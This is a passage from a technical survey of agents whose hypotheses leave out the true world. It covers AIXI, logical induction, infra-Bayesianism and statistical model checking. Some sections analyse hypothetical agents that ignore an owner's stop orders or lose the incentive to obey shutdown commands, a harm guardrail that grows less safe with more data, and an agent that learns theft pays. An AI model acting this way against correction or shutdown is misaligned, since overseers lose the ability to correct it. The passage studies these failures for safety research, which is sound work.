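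A short program can describe a very large world, so the world's size alone doesn't show that an agent's hypotheses must leave it out. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe. It still couldn't work out most of their consequences, more for lack of computing time than memory, and a Bayesian agent needs those consequences to update.

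A hypothesis also only has to give the right probabilities for what the agent will observe, not reproduce the whole world. If the agent watches a lighthouse that flashes every ten seconds, a short program can predict the light perfectly, however much computation it would take to simulate the sea around it. So the agent with 1,000 programs may well have one that predicts the lighthouse exactly, even though none of them describes its universe.

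The argument is much stronger when the observations depend on computation as demanding as the agent's own. The two commuters were in this position, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern example of a self-driving car whose driving style other drivers learn to anticipate. Soares imagines a box with ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or crack the box and take all ten, but cracking it requires so much computation that the agent may heat up, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects the heat. An environment in the usual sense responds only to actions, so it can't treat two agents differently because one thought harder before taking the same action. No class of such environments can therefore fully describe the box.

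An agent whose hypotheses leave out the true environment loses its performance guarantee, but it may still do well. Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether AIXI, the agent that uses the universal mixture, performs well without realizability.

### Good predictions and bad actions

The main reply to the argument, which Demski and Garrabrant raise themselves, is that a mixture predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, even if none is true. AIXI's forecasts are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, so one needn't read AIXI as assuming that the world is computable.

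They answer that even when prediction error is bounded, beliefs can swing for ever, as with the fair coin, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes can be wrong. They also note that the known optimality results for AIXI's *actions* do assume realizability. One result, which is nearly true by definition, holds when the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior. Another, for a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, requires the environment to be in the class.

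The bound doesn't cover actions the agent never takes, such as the driver's back road. If the class is misspecified, even trying those actions may not help, as with the email shop.

The bound offers little protection against rare disasters either. Suppose the best hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, so the agent's regret can reach 13.8 nats. That hypothesis gives some action a 10 per cent chance of disaster, while the agent's mixture gives it 0.1 per cent. If the disaster happens, the agent's regret rises by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The bound allows three such mistakes, and the first may be fatal, even if the best hypothesis is true. When the truth is missing from the class, the best-fit hypothesis may also understate the danger, as hypothesis A did in the earlier bet on disasters.

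### A failure that can be proved

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines in detail the simplest embedded version of AIXI, which researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail to learn. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, whereas their *joint AIXI* applies the universal mixture to actions and observations as a single sequence. The agent's own choices aren't computable, so the process that generates this sequence is outside the class.

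Suppose, for example, that the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. One hypothesis contains this rule but models the agent's actions as fair coin tosses. Another predicts the actions perfectly but gives the reward only a 90 per cent chance of matching. The first has a log loss of 0.69 nats per step from the actions, and the second has a log loss of 0.11 from the rewards. Bayes' rule therefore favours the second, and the agent comes to believe something false about its environment because that hypothesis better predicts the agent's own actions.

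Wyeth and Hutter prove that the universal mixture can fail in this same environment, even though it contains far more hypotheses. For some sequence of actions, its forecasts never settle on the rule that the reward copies the action, and its total log-loss on the rewards grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total loss stays finite because the copying rule is in its class.

The theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also found a partial repair. The universal mixture leaves some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that stop producing output. If the agent rescales its forecasts so that they sum to one, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The question is open for environments with randomness.

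Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, which restores realizability, though they consider its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation. They don't conclude that theorists should give up realizability.

### Learning what people want

Some alignment researchers hope to build agents that learn human preferences instead of following a fixed goal. Such an agent has a reason to accept correction. If it is unsure what its owner wants, an order to stop is evidence that it was about to do something the owner would dislike. But this reasoning works only if one of the agent's hypotheses can explain the order.

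Suppose a gardening robot can save an hour by driving across a flowerbed. It thinks its owner values the hour at either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. The owner, who loves the flowers, tells it to stop. The short cut is worth taking under both hypotheses, so both give this order a probability of 10 per cent. The robot's beliefs don't change, and it drives on. Twenty such orders in a row would have a probability of only $10^{-20}$ under both hypotheses, but they still wouldn't change the robot's beliefs, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other.

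If the robot also has a third hypothesis, with a prior weight of 1 per cent, under which the damage makes the short cut worth −3, each order to stop multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by nine. After one order its weight is 8 per cent, and the robot still expects driving on to do good. After two, the weight is 45 per cent and the robot stops.

Learning can also remove the uncertainty that made the agent defer to its owner. An agent that has become certain of its owner's true preferences does no harm by ignoring a mistaken order. But by Berk's theorem, a misspecified agent can become just as certain of preferences that are only the best fit among its hypotheses.

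In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can do better than one that simply obeys. They then examined how the first robot's performance degrades when its model leaves out features the person cares about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. In 2018, Ryan Carey constructed cases in which an error in the agent's model of rewards removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argued that obedience to such commands should depend on something easier to verify than the agent's entire prior, such as one small module.

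Soares and Fallenstein had argued that an agent uncertain about values may welcome information about which values in its framework are right, but still resist any attempt to change the framework. Adding more hypotheses about preferences helps only if the designers think of the right ones.

### A guardrail that needs the truth

A Bayesian model could also check another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose blocking any action whose probability of harm may be too high. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it.

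If one of the hypotheses is correct, a guardrail that used the highest probability of harm under any of them would be safe, but it might block nearly everything. The proposed guardrail therefore also takes each hypothesis's plausibility into account. Let $w(\nu)$ be the posterior weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and $h(\nu)$ the probability of harm under it. The guardrail picks the hypothesis $c$ with the largest product $w(\nu)\,h(\nu)$ and uses $h(c)$ as its estimate.

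If the data are independent draws and the truth $\mu$ has positive prior weight in a countable class of distinct hypotheses, $\mu$ eventually has the largest posterior weight. The bound then takes one line:

$$w(c)\,h(c) \ge w(\mu)\,h(\mu) \quad\text{and}\quad w(\mu) \ge w(c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(c) \ge h(\mu).$$

The theorem guarantees that this point eventually arrives but gives no bound on when. Bengio and colleagues also cover data that aren't independent, and state that their bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight.

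When the truth is missing, they note, the posterior still concentrates on the best-fit hypotheses. If there is a single best fit, then by the same algebra the guardrail's estimate is eventually at least the probability of harm *under that hypothesis*, but the true probability may be higher.

In the earlier bet on disasters, the true probability is 1 per cent. Hypothesis B gives this figure, but hypothesis A, the best fit, gives 0.1 per cent. With equal weights, the guardrail picks B and estimates 1 per cent, which is correct. Once more data have given A over ten times B's weight, the guardrail picks A and estimates 0.1 per cent, so the extra data have made it less safe. Always using the most pessimistic hypothesis would have kept the estimate at 1 per cent. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from 2020, develops this kind of worst-case reasoning. Even worst-case reasoning gives a valid bound only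 if some hypothesis is at least as pessimistic as the truth.

### A market in place of hypotheses

An agent that can't work out what its own hypotheses imply is *logically uncertain*. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability one to every logical consequence of a known fact.

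Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. So if a Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior over mathematical claims and updates on whatever it proves, every hypothesis it can use is false, and its beliefs can swing wildly as proofs come in.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.70 is a 70 per cent belief. Each day a theorem prover may settle some claims, and *traders*, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell shares. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses are those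 in outcomes that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

This criterion stops beliefs from swinging for ever. Suppose the price of some claim kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 0.20 per cycle and never risking more than 0.40. The market would be exploitable, so a logical inductor's prices must converge. (The rules require traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so this one would have to buy and sell gradually.)

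*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, states the main theorem: for any theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion. The construction gives traders limited budgets, combines their orders, and each day searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, however the claims turn out. Successful traders gain influence over prices, much as successful hypotheses gain weight in a mixture.

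Unlike a hypothesis, a trader doesn't have to make predictions about everything. In the town where the chance of rain is 70 per cent after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one, suppose a market prices rain at 0.40 every day. A trader that uses only the fact that rain tends to follow rain can buy after wet days and gain 0.30 a share on average. Similarly, if a fast program lists mathematical claims that are all true but very slow to prove, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 1 along the list, often long before the proofs are found.

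None of this requires a true hypothesis, but the guarantees hold only in the long run. A trader may make a large profit before the market adjusts, and the known construction is far too slow to use.

### Prices for actions nobody takes

Logical induction also doesn't specify how an agent should act. An agent might set up a market in claims such as "if I take the back road, the trip will take 20 minutes" and choose the action with the best price. But if it never takes the back road, no trip ever settles the bet, so traders can't profit by correcting a wrong price. An agent that is certain it won't take an action also has to divide zero by zero to calculate the probability of an outcome given that action.

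Reasoning by proof can be worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it could prove "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". It would take the five, and the second half of the claim would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, a claim is provable whenever one can prove that its provability would make it true, so given enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

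An agent that is forced to try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, gets evidence about each one, but Demski and Garrabrant show that this evidence can mislead it. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, so the agent would learn that stealing is profitable, even though it would lose the job if it had a settled policy of stealing.

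Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has an agent follow the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. This does better when others can predict the agent. But it works only if the agent's starting beliefs cover every situation it might meet, and an agent smaller than its world can't have such beliefs.

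## Infra-Bayesianism, which reasons with sets of environments (2020–2026)

An agent that can't describe the whole world may still know something definite about part of it. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, built a theory of learning on this idea and called it *infra-Bayesianism*. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) gave the first full account. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described the theory as a framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring.

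A hypothesis in this theory is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The members agree on some features of the world and differ in every possible way on the rest. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members. If $\Psi$ is the set and $f$ the reward from some plan, the agent values the plan at

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f],$$

its expected reward under the least favourable member, and chooses the plan with the highest such value. Decision theorists call this rule *maximin*.

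### What precise hypotheses get wrong

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a coin whose results come in blocks of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. An agent whose hypotheses include every fixed bias never finds a good approximation. At the end of each long block, it assigns a probability of about two-thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next block.

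In her main example, an opponent called Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can predict how any player will reply. It asks one of the two, and the player may decline or bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and that his reply has no effect on the truth. He therefore expects to gain 0.05 by betting, so he bets. But the replies he would give to the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. He loses 0.475 a round on average.

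Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, also treats the answers as two fair coin tosses, but her credal set allows Omega's choice of question to depend on them in any way. For every way of betting, the set contains a distribution under which she loses 0.475 on average. Declining is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines. Bob could also learn to decline if he had a hypothesis under which he loses most bets whatever he replies. Gelb regards this as a strange theory of cause and effect, whereas Ingrid avoids the loss without any theory of how Omega chooses.

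Gelb argues, as Soares did, that an agent can't include hypotheses that need more computation than it has. A reader points out in a comment on Gelb's post that an agent can sometimes test a hypothesis without being able to compute it in general. Suppose an unknown function labels each network with the size of either its largest group of mutually connected points or its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both sizes are very hard to compute for large networks. But in a fully connected network of 50 points, the largest connected group has 50 points and the largest unconnected group has 1, so a learner that can choose its examples needs only this one to identify the function. A reply accepts the point but calls such cases contrived, and argues that no class of hypotheses one could write down in practice is both feasible to learn and broad enough to contain an exact description of the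 universe.

### A sequence with a rule for every second bit

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The sequence might begin 00 11 00 00 11. Before each bit, the agent may accept a bet on Omega's terms or pass.

The credal set for this rule contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be copies. Betting that an even bit is a copy wins 1.1 under all of these distributions. For any bet on an odd bit, the set contains a distribution under which that bet is certain to lose. The agent therefore bets only on the even bits, which guarantees it 1.1 per pair.

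A precise hypothesis must also give probabilities for the odd bits, and if it predicts them poorly, a Bayesian can give up a perfect rule. This happened in the earlier example of a reward that copies the agent's action, where the Bayesian gave up the hypothesis with the true rule for one that predicted the actions better.

The universal mixture largely avoids this problem because it contains so many hypotheses. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that its forecasts for the even bits approach certainty whatever the odd bits are, even if no program could generate them. The same holds for any computable rule that fixes some of the bits. The result requires the agent to rescale the mixture's forecasts so that they sum to one, as Wyeth and Hutter later did for joint AIXI. Without rescaling, the forecasts for the even bits can fail to approach certainty.

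The proof concerns programs that reproduce the record so far and then break the rule. Since the rule is computable, one can cut off each program's output at its first violation, so that the program specifies one finite string, including where it ends. As the record grows, programs that specify an endpoint make up a vanishing share of the total weight of programs that match it, so the weight on the wrong bit vanishes too.

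That last step relied on a theorem known to Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane only from private communication. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report that they found no public version of its proof. They use a different argument to show that the sum of the squared errors on the rule's bits is finite, which implies that the errors approach zero. Their bound grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for the rule, and for a 20-bit program it includes a factor of about a trillion. They don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible in general, but they prove one for rules that label examples, such as pictures, within a known computing time. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit for some rules, though slowly, whereas the central bound keeps it finite if the whole sequence is computable.

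These results leave much less reason to use credal sets to *predict* partial patterns. An agent that acts still has a reason to use them, because the theorems cover only the bits that the rule fixes. Suppose an opponent sets every odd bit to the value to which the mixture gives the lower probability. The mixture always gives one of the two values a probability of at least one half, so an agent that maximizes expected reward always bets on the odd bit, and it loses 1 every time. Once this agent has learned the copying rule, it earns 0.1 per pair of bits, while the agent with the credal set earns 1.1.

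The comparison goes the other way if the odd bits are predictable. If they are all 1, the universal mixture soon learns this and the agent earns 2.2 a pair, while an agent whose only hypothesis is the copying rule still earns 1.1. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore have several credal sets, with a prior weight $w_i$ on each set $\Psi_i$, and value a plan at

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\Psi_i}[f].$$

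An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each set of environments, then averages across the sets using its prior weights. For example, an agent might give the copying rule a weight of 95 per cent and put the rest on the set of all distributions, which allows anything to happen. A bet on an even bit is then worth 0.95 × 1.1 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.995, so the agent still bets. If the agent would do equally badly under a hypothesis whatever it did, that hypothesis lowers the value of every plan by the same amount and so doesn't affect its choice.

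### Updating without changing one's mind

An agent that updates a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately, may abandon a plan that was best at the start, even though it has seen nothing unexpected. Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this problem with two environments. The version here changes one of their rewards from 0 to 0.1 to make the effect clearer.

An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 for naming the other. In the second, Reverse, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments, and its policies are deterministic. After tails, saying "tails" is at least as good as saying "heads" in both environments, so the agent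 only has to choose what to say after heads.

| What the agent says after heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valued before the toss* | | | |
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "Heads" | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *After heads, each environment updated separately* | | | |
| "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, updating each environment separately makes "heads" look better, so the agent breaks its plan. The update discards what the agent would have earned had the coin landed tails, an expected 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. The agent had planned to protect itself against Reverse because of that difference.

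The repair is to keep this information. An *affine measure* is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ a scale factor and $b$ an offset. It values a plan with reward $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

At the start, $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. After each observation, the agent updates $\mu$ by Bayes' rule, multiplies $\lambda$ by the probability of the observation under the old $\mu$, and adds to $b$ the expected reward from the branches the observation ruled out. After heads, $\lambda$ is therefore 0.5 for both Copy and Reverse, while $b$ is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse.

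| After heads, with offsets | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

These are the values from before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Without the offset, the scale factor could make a distribution the worst case merely because it gave the observation a low probability. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, and the agent earns 1 whatever happens. Scaling alone would reduce the two values to 0.5 and 0.01, so the second distribution would become the worst case. Adding the offsets, 0.5 and 0.99, restores both values to 1.

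An *infradistribution* is, roughly, a set of affine measures, normalized so that a guaranteed reward of 0 has a worst-case value of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 has a worst-case value of 1. In the coin example, normalizing means subtracting 0.25 from each value and dividing by 0.5. "Tails" still ranks above "heads", with worst-case values of 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

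Unlike a Bayesian's posterior, which depends only on the prior and the evidence, the offset also depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done in situations that never arose. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same starting set and the same observations can therefore end up with different infradistributions because their rewards differ.

Diffractor and Kosoy also cover environments that respond to the agent's policy, as Omega does. They replace such an environment with a set of ordinary ones, each with a fixed prediction of the policy, and give the agent an infinite reward if it ever departs from the prediction. The worst case then never involves a wrong prediction, so the agent chooses as if the prediction were always right. They call this the "Nirvana trick", and with infinite rewards it works only for policies that don't randomize.

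### Regret against a guaranteed value

A learning agent needs some assurance that it will eventually do as well as its best true hypothesis allows. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies this for bandits in which each arm has its own fixed but unknown credal set. In every round, an opponent may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Suppose the first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 can vary between 30 and 70 per cent, and the second arm's between 40 and 80. An agent that knew these ranges could guarantee itself an expected reward of 0.4 per round by playing the second arm. Kosoy measures regret against that guaranteed value. Her optimistic algorithm is related to those used for ordinary linear bandits, and she proves an upper bound on its regret for hypothesis classes with a similar linear structure. She also proves lower bounds in special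 cases.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a much wider range of problems. A model $M$ gives each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The environment is *consistent* with $M$ if, after every history, the true distribution for each action lies in that action's set. It may change over time and respond to what the agent has done. If $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of $a$ under $M$, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

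$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \left( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right] \right),$$

where $\theta$ is the environment and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$.

Several models can be true at once. If one true model guarantees a reward of 0.4 per round and a more detailed one guarantees 0.6, an agent with low regret against every model in its class must earn about 0.6 or more. Adding vaguer models to the class therefore doesn't lower the standard the agent must meet.

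For linear problems of the kind Kosoy had studied, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, leaving out logarithms. Their bound is proportional to the dimension $Z$ of the model class, where the earlier one was proportional to $Z^2$. They also cover an agent that faces $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where an opponent partly controls how the state changes. Their bound is of order

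$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

compared with $H^2 (SAT^2)^{1/3}$ in earlier work. The new bound is better once $T$ exceeds about $S^7A/H^6$. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that takes only about 20 episodes, but with 100 states and 10 actions it takes about a billion.

The average loss per round therefore goes to zero, whereas the bandit algorithms with a single wrong reward model could keep losing a fixed amount each round. Part of the difference is that the bandit algorithms' loss is measured against the best arm, while the infra-Bayesian algorithms' loss is measured only against the reward that a true model guarantees. The best policy in hindsight would be a more demanding benchmark, but for some problems of this kind the regret against it is exponential in the number of steps.

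The algorithm that Appel and Kosoy analyse must learn which sets are true. One can reject a set when the outcomes fall outside it. If a model puts an arm's chance of paying at 40 per cent or more, and 1,000 pulls pay 35 per cent of the time, the shortfall is more than three standard errors and the model is almost certainly wrong. A rate of 50 per cent would fit that model, but it would also fit a narrower one that allows only 45 to 55 per cent. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a one-sided measure of distance, under which a wide set can imitate a narrow one but not the reverse. Their estimator works like a prediction market, as a logical inductor does. In each round, the algorithm draws its action at random from a distribution. It chooses the distribution to keep regret low under every model that actions drawn from it would hardly distinguish from the current estimate.

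These algorithms aren't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any efficient algorithm for the episodic problem achieves regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but together they determine which classes allow regret to grow no faster than $T$ raised to some power less than 1.

### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many affine measures, but only its corner points are needed to find the worst case. Updating creates no new corners, so the agent only has to store and update a short list of these points. With a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems, as the theory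 predicts.

One test uses the two arms with chances of reward of 30 to 70 and 40 to 80 per cent, which may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm because its worst case is better. Its regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 a round, compared with up to 0.5 for an agent that always plays the first. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have chosen the second arm. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a sensible Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing in this test, since it would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving higher rewards.

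They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. The open box held 1, and the closed box held 10 or nothing. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, and both boxes when the accuracy was lower. It knew the rewards and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

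The *trap bandit* does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70 per cent and which with a probability of 30 per cent. The world is also either safe or risky, and in a risky world the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the arm with the 70 per cent chance. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is safe.

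| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

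The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of a large loss at each pull of the trapped arm. With those settings, each pull of that arm in a risky world yields an average of 9.6 less than the other arm, so the typical infra-Bayesian run includes just one such pull. The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until a large loss reveals the danger, which happens within 100 pulls about 63 per cent of the time.

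In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm gives 0.4 less reward than the better arm, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided that arm, because in a risky world it would be the trap. Since the agent never went back, it couldn't find out that the world was safe. This caution loses 0.4 per pull in a safe world and gains 9.6 per pull in a risky one, so it raises the average reward only if more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky.

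The Bayesian's hypothesis class contains both kinds of world, so the trap bandit tests a badly chosen prior rather than a missing hypothesis. By the same arithmetic, a Bayesian who gave risky worlds any probability well above 4 per cent would have been just as cautious. Nobody had to choose that probability for the infra-Bayesian agent, but when risky worlds really were rare, the agent couldn't use that information.

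The implemented agent also lacks the guarantees in Appel and Kosoy's work. For its regret to grow more slowly than $T$ in safe worlds, it would have to test the better-paying arm occasionally, but it takes the action with the best worst case in every round. Aryal and colleagues state that its regret is still linear, and that larger hypothesis classes and problems with several steps remain to be tackled.

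### How wide the sets should be

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. Its regret bounds apply only if the environment is consistent with at least one model in the class. The set of all distributions always contains the true one, but an agent using that set would never bet, because every bet could lose under some distribution in it. A useful set therefore has to exclude some distributions, and the true one may be among them.

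In the sequence of copied bits, a single copying error would rule out the set that makes the copies certain. A designer who expects errors could instead use a set under which each even bit has at least a 95 per cent probability of being a copy. This guarantees 0.995 for each even bit. Lowering the minimum to 60 per cent covers many more environments but guarantees only 0.26, and below about 48 per cent the agent does better by passing. Economists who study agents that doubt their own models also have to choose the size of such a set.

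The designer could include sets with different limits in the class, such as 60, 80, 95 and 99 per cent. An agent with low regret would then come to earn at least what is guaranteed by the strictest set that contains the true environment. If copies were right 97 per cent of the time, whatever the history, that would be the 95 per cent set, and the agent would not need to know what causes the errors. This requires much less than having the true environment as a hypothesis, but someone must still have thought of the copying rule.

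## Agents that allow for error in their own model (2013–2026)

An agent can use an ordinary probabilistic model and still treat it as an approximation. The agent might test the model and replace it if it fails, or keep it but rely on it less. Most economists who study misspecification assume that agents never suspect their models are wrong, and so do neither. In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo say that research on agents who do suspect this is only now emerging. Many statisticians, however, already tested their models routinely.

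### Checking a model against simulated data

A *posterior predictive check* asks whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. The statistician draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. They then choose a summary of the data, $T$, and calculate how often the simulated value exceeds the real one:

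$$\Pr\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\bigr).$$

A result very close to 0 or 1 means that the real data would be surprising if the model were true.

Suppose the rain agent that treats days as independent has seen 1,000 days, 400 of them wet. In its simulations, the weather changes between wet and dry about 480 times, with a standard deviation of about 17. If rain really follows 70 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry days, the real record has only about 240 changes, far outside the simulated range. Checking the number of wet days would not have revealed the error, because the agent fitted its rate to that number. A check can therefore reveal only errors that affect the chosen summary.

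In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010; journal version 2013), Gelman and Shalizi argue that good Bayesian practice depends on model checking, even though it lies outside Bayesian updating. Scientists have to check an idealized Bayesian agent's calculations because they don't share its certainty that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. In the social sciences, they write, every model in use is false, and enough data would reject any of them. Checks are therefore meant to find out how a model fails and whether the failure matters for the question at hand.

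One of their examples comes from work by Gelman and Gary King on redrawing the boundaries of American legislative districts. The first model assumed that redrawing shifted the advantage of one party by a constant amount. A graph of the data against the model showed this was wrong, so Gelman and King fitted a model with different slopes for redrawn and unchanged districts. They found that the main effect of redrawing was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party it had favoured. They specified the second model only after they saw the first one fail.

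The statistician Mark Schervish had objected in 1995 that such tests have no place in Bayesian inference. He argued that the hypothesis class should already contain every distribution one is willing to consider, so rejecting the whole class means giving up probability models altogether. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because the statistician would have to decide how probable it makes the data, and that decision can change the results substantially. They also point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

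Another reason Gelman and Shalizi distrust the posterior probabilities of whole models is that these can depend heavily on details of the prior that hardly affect anything else. Suppose 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.3. One model fixes the true mean at zero, and the other gives it a normal prior centred on zero. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, the data favour the second model by 8.6 to 1. If the prior has a standard deviation of 100, the data favour the first model by 11 to 1, although the second model's estimate of the mean is 0.30 either way. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that contains both as special cases.

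Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks detect errors often enough. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that his philosophy is underdeveloped. His philosophy also relies on a scientist to choose which summaries of the data to check and to think of a better model, so it doesn't include a procedure for an agent working without a scientist.

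### Errors that no rival model can displace

Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that learns and acts within one model but can switch to a rival model. The agent compares the probability of all its observations so far under each model, and switches if the probability under the rival is higher by more than a fixed factor, such as 20.

Ba calls a model *globally robust* if the agent has some chance of ending up with it for good, whatever the rival model is. She proves that a false model can be globally robust, and that this happens exactly when the model has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only this model would have a positive chance of settling on.

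In such an equilibrium, the model gives the right probabilities to everything the agent sees, so a rival model can predict the data better only by chance. The ratio of the rival's probability for the data to the model's is then a martingale that starts at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound applies to every rival of the model held by the driver who never tries the back road. Even a rival that is right about the back road predicts her highway trips no better than her model does.

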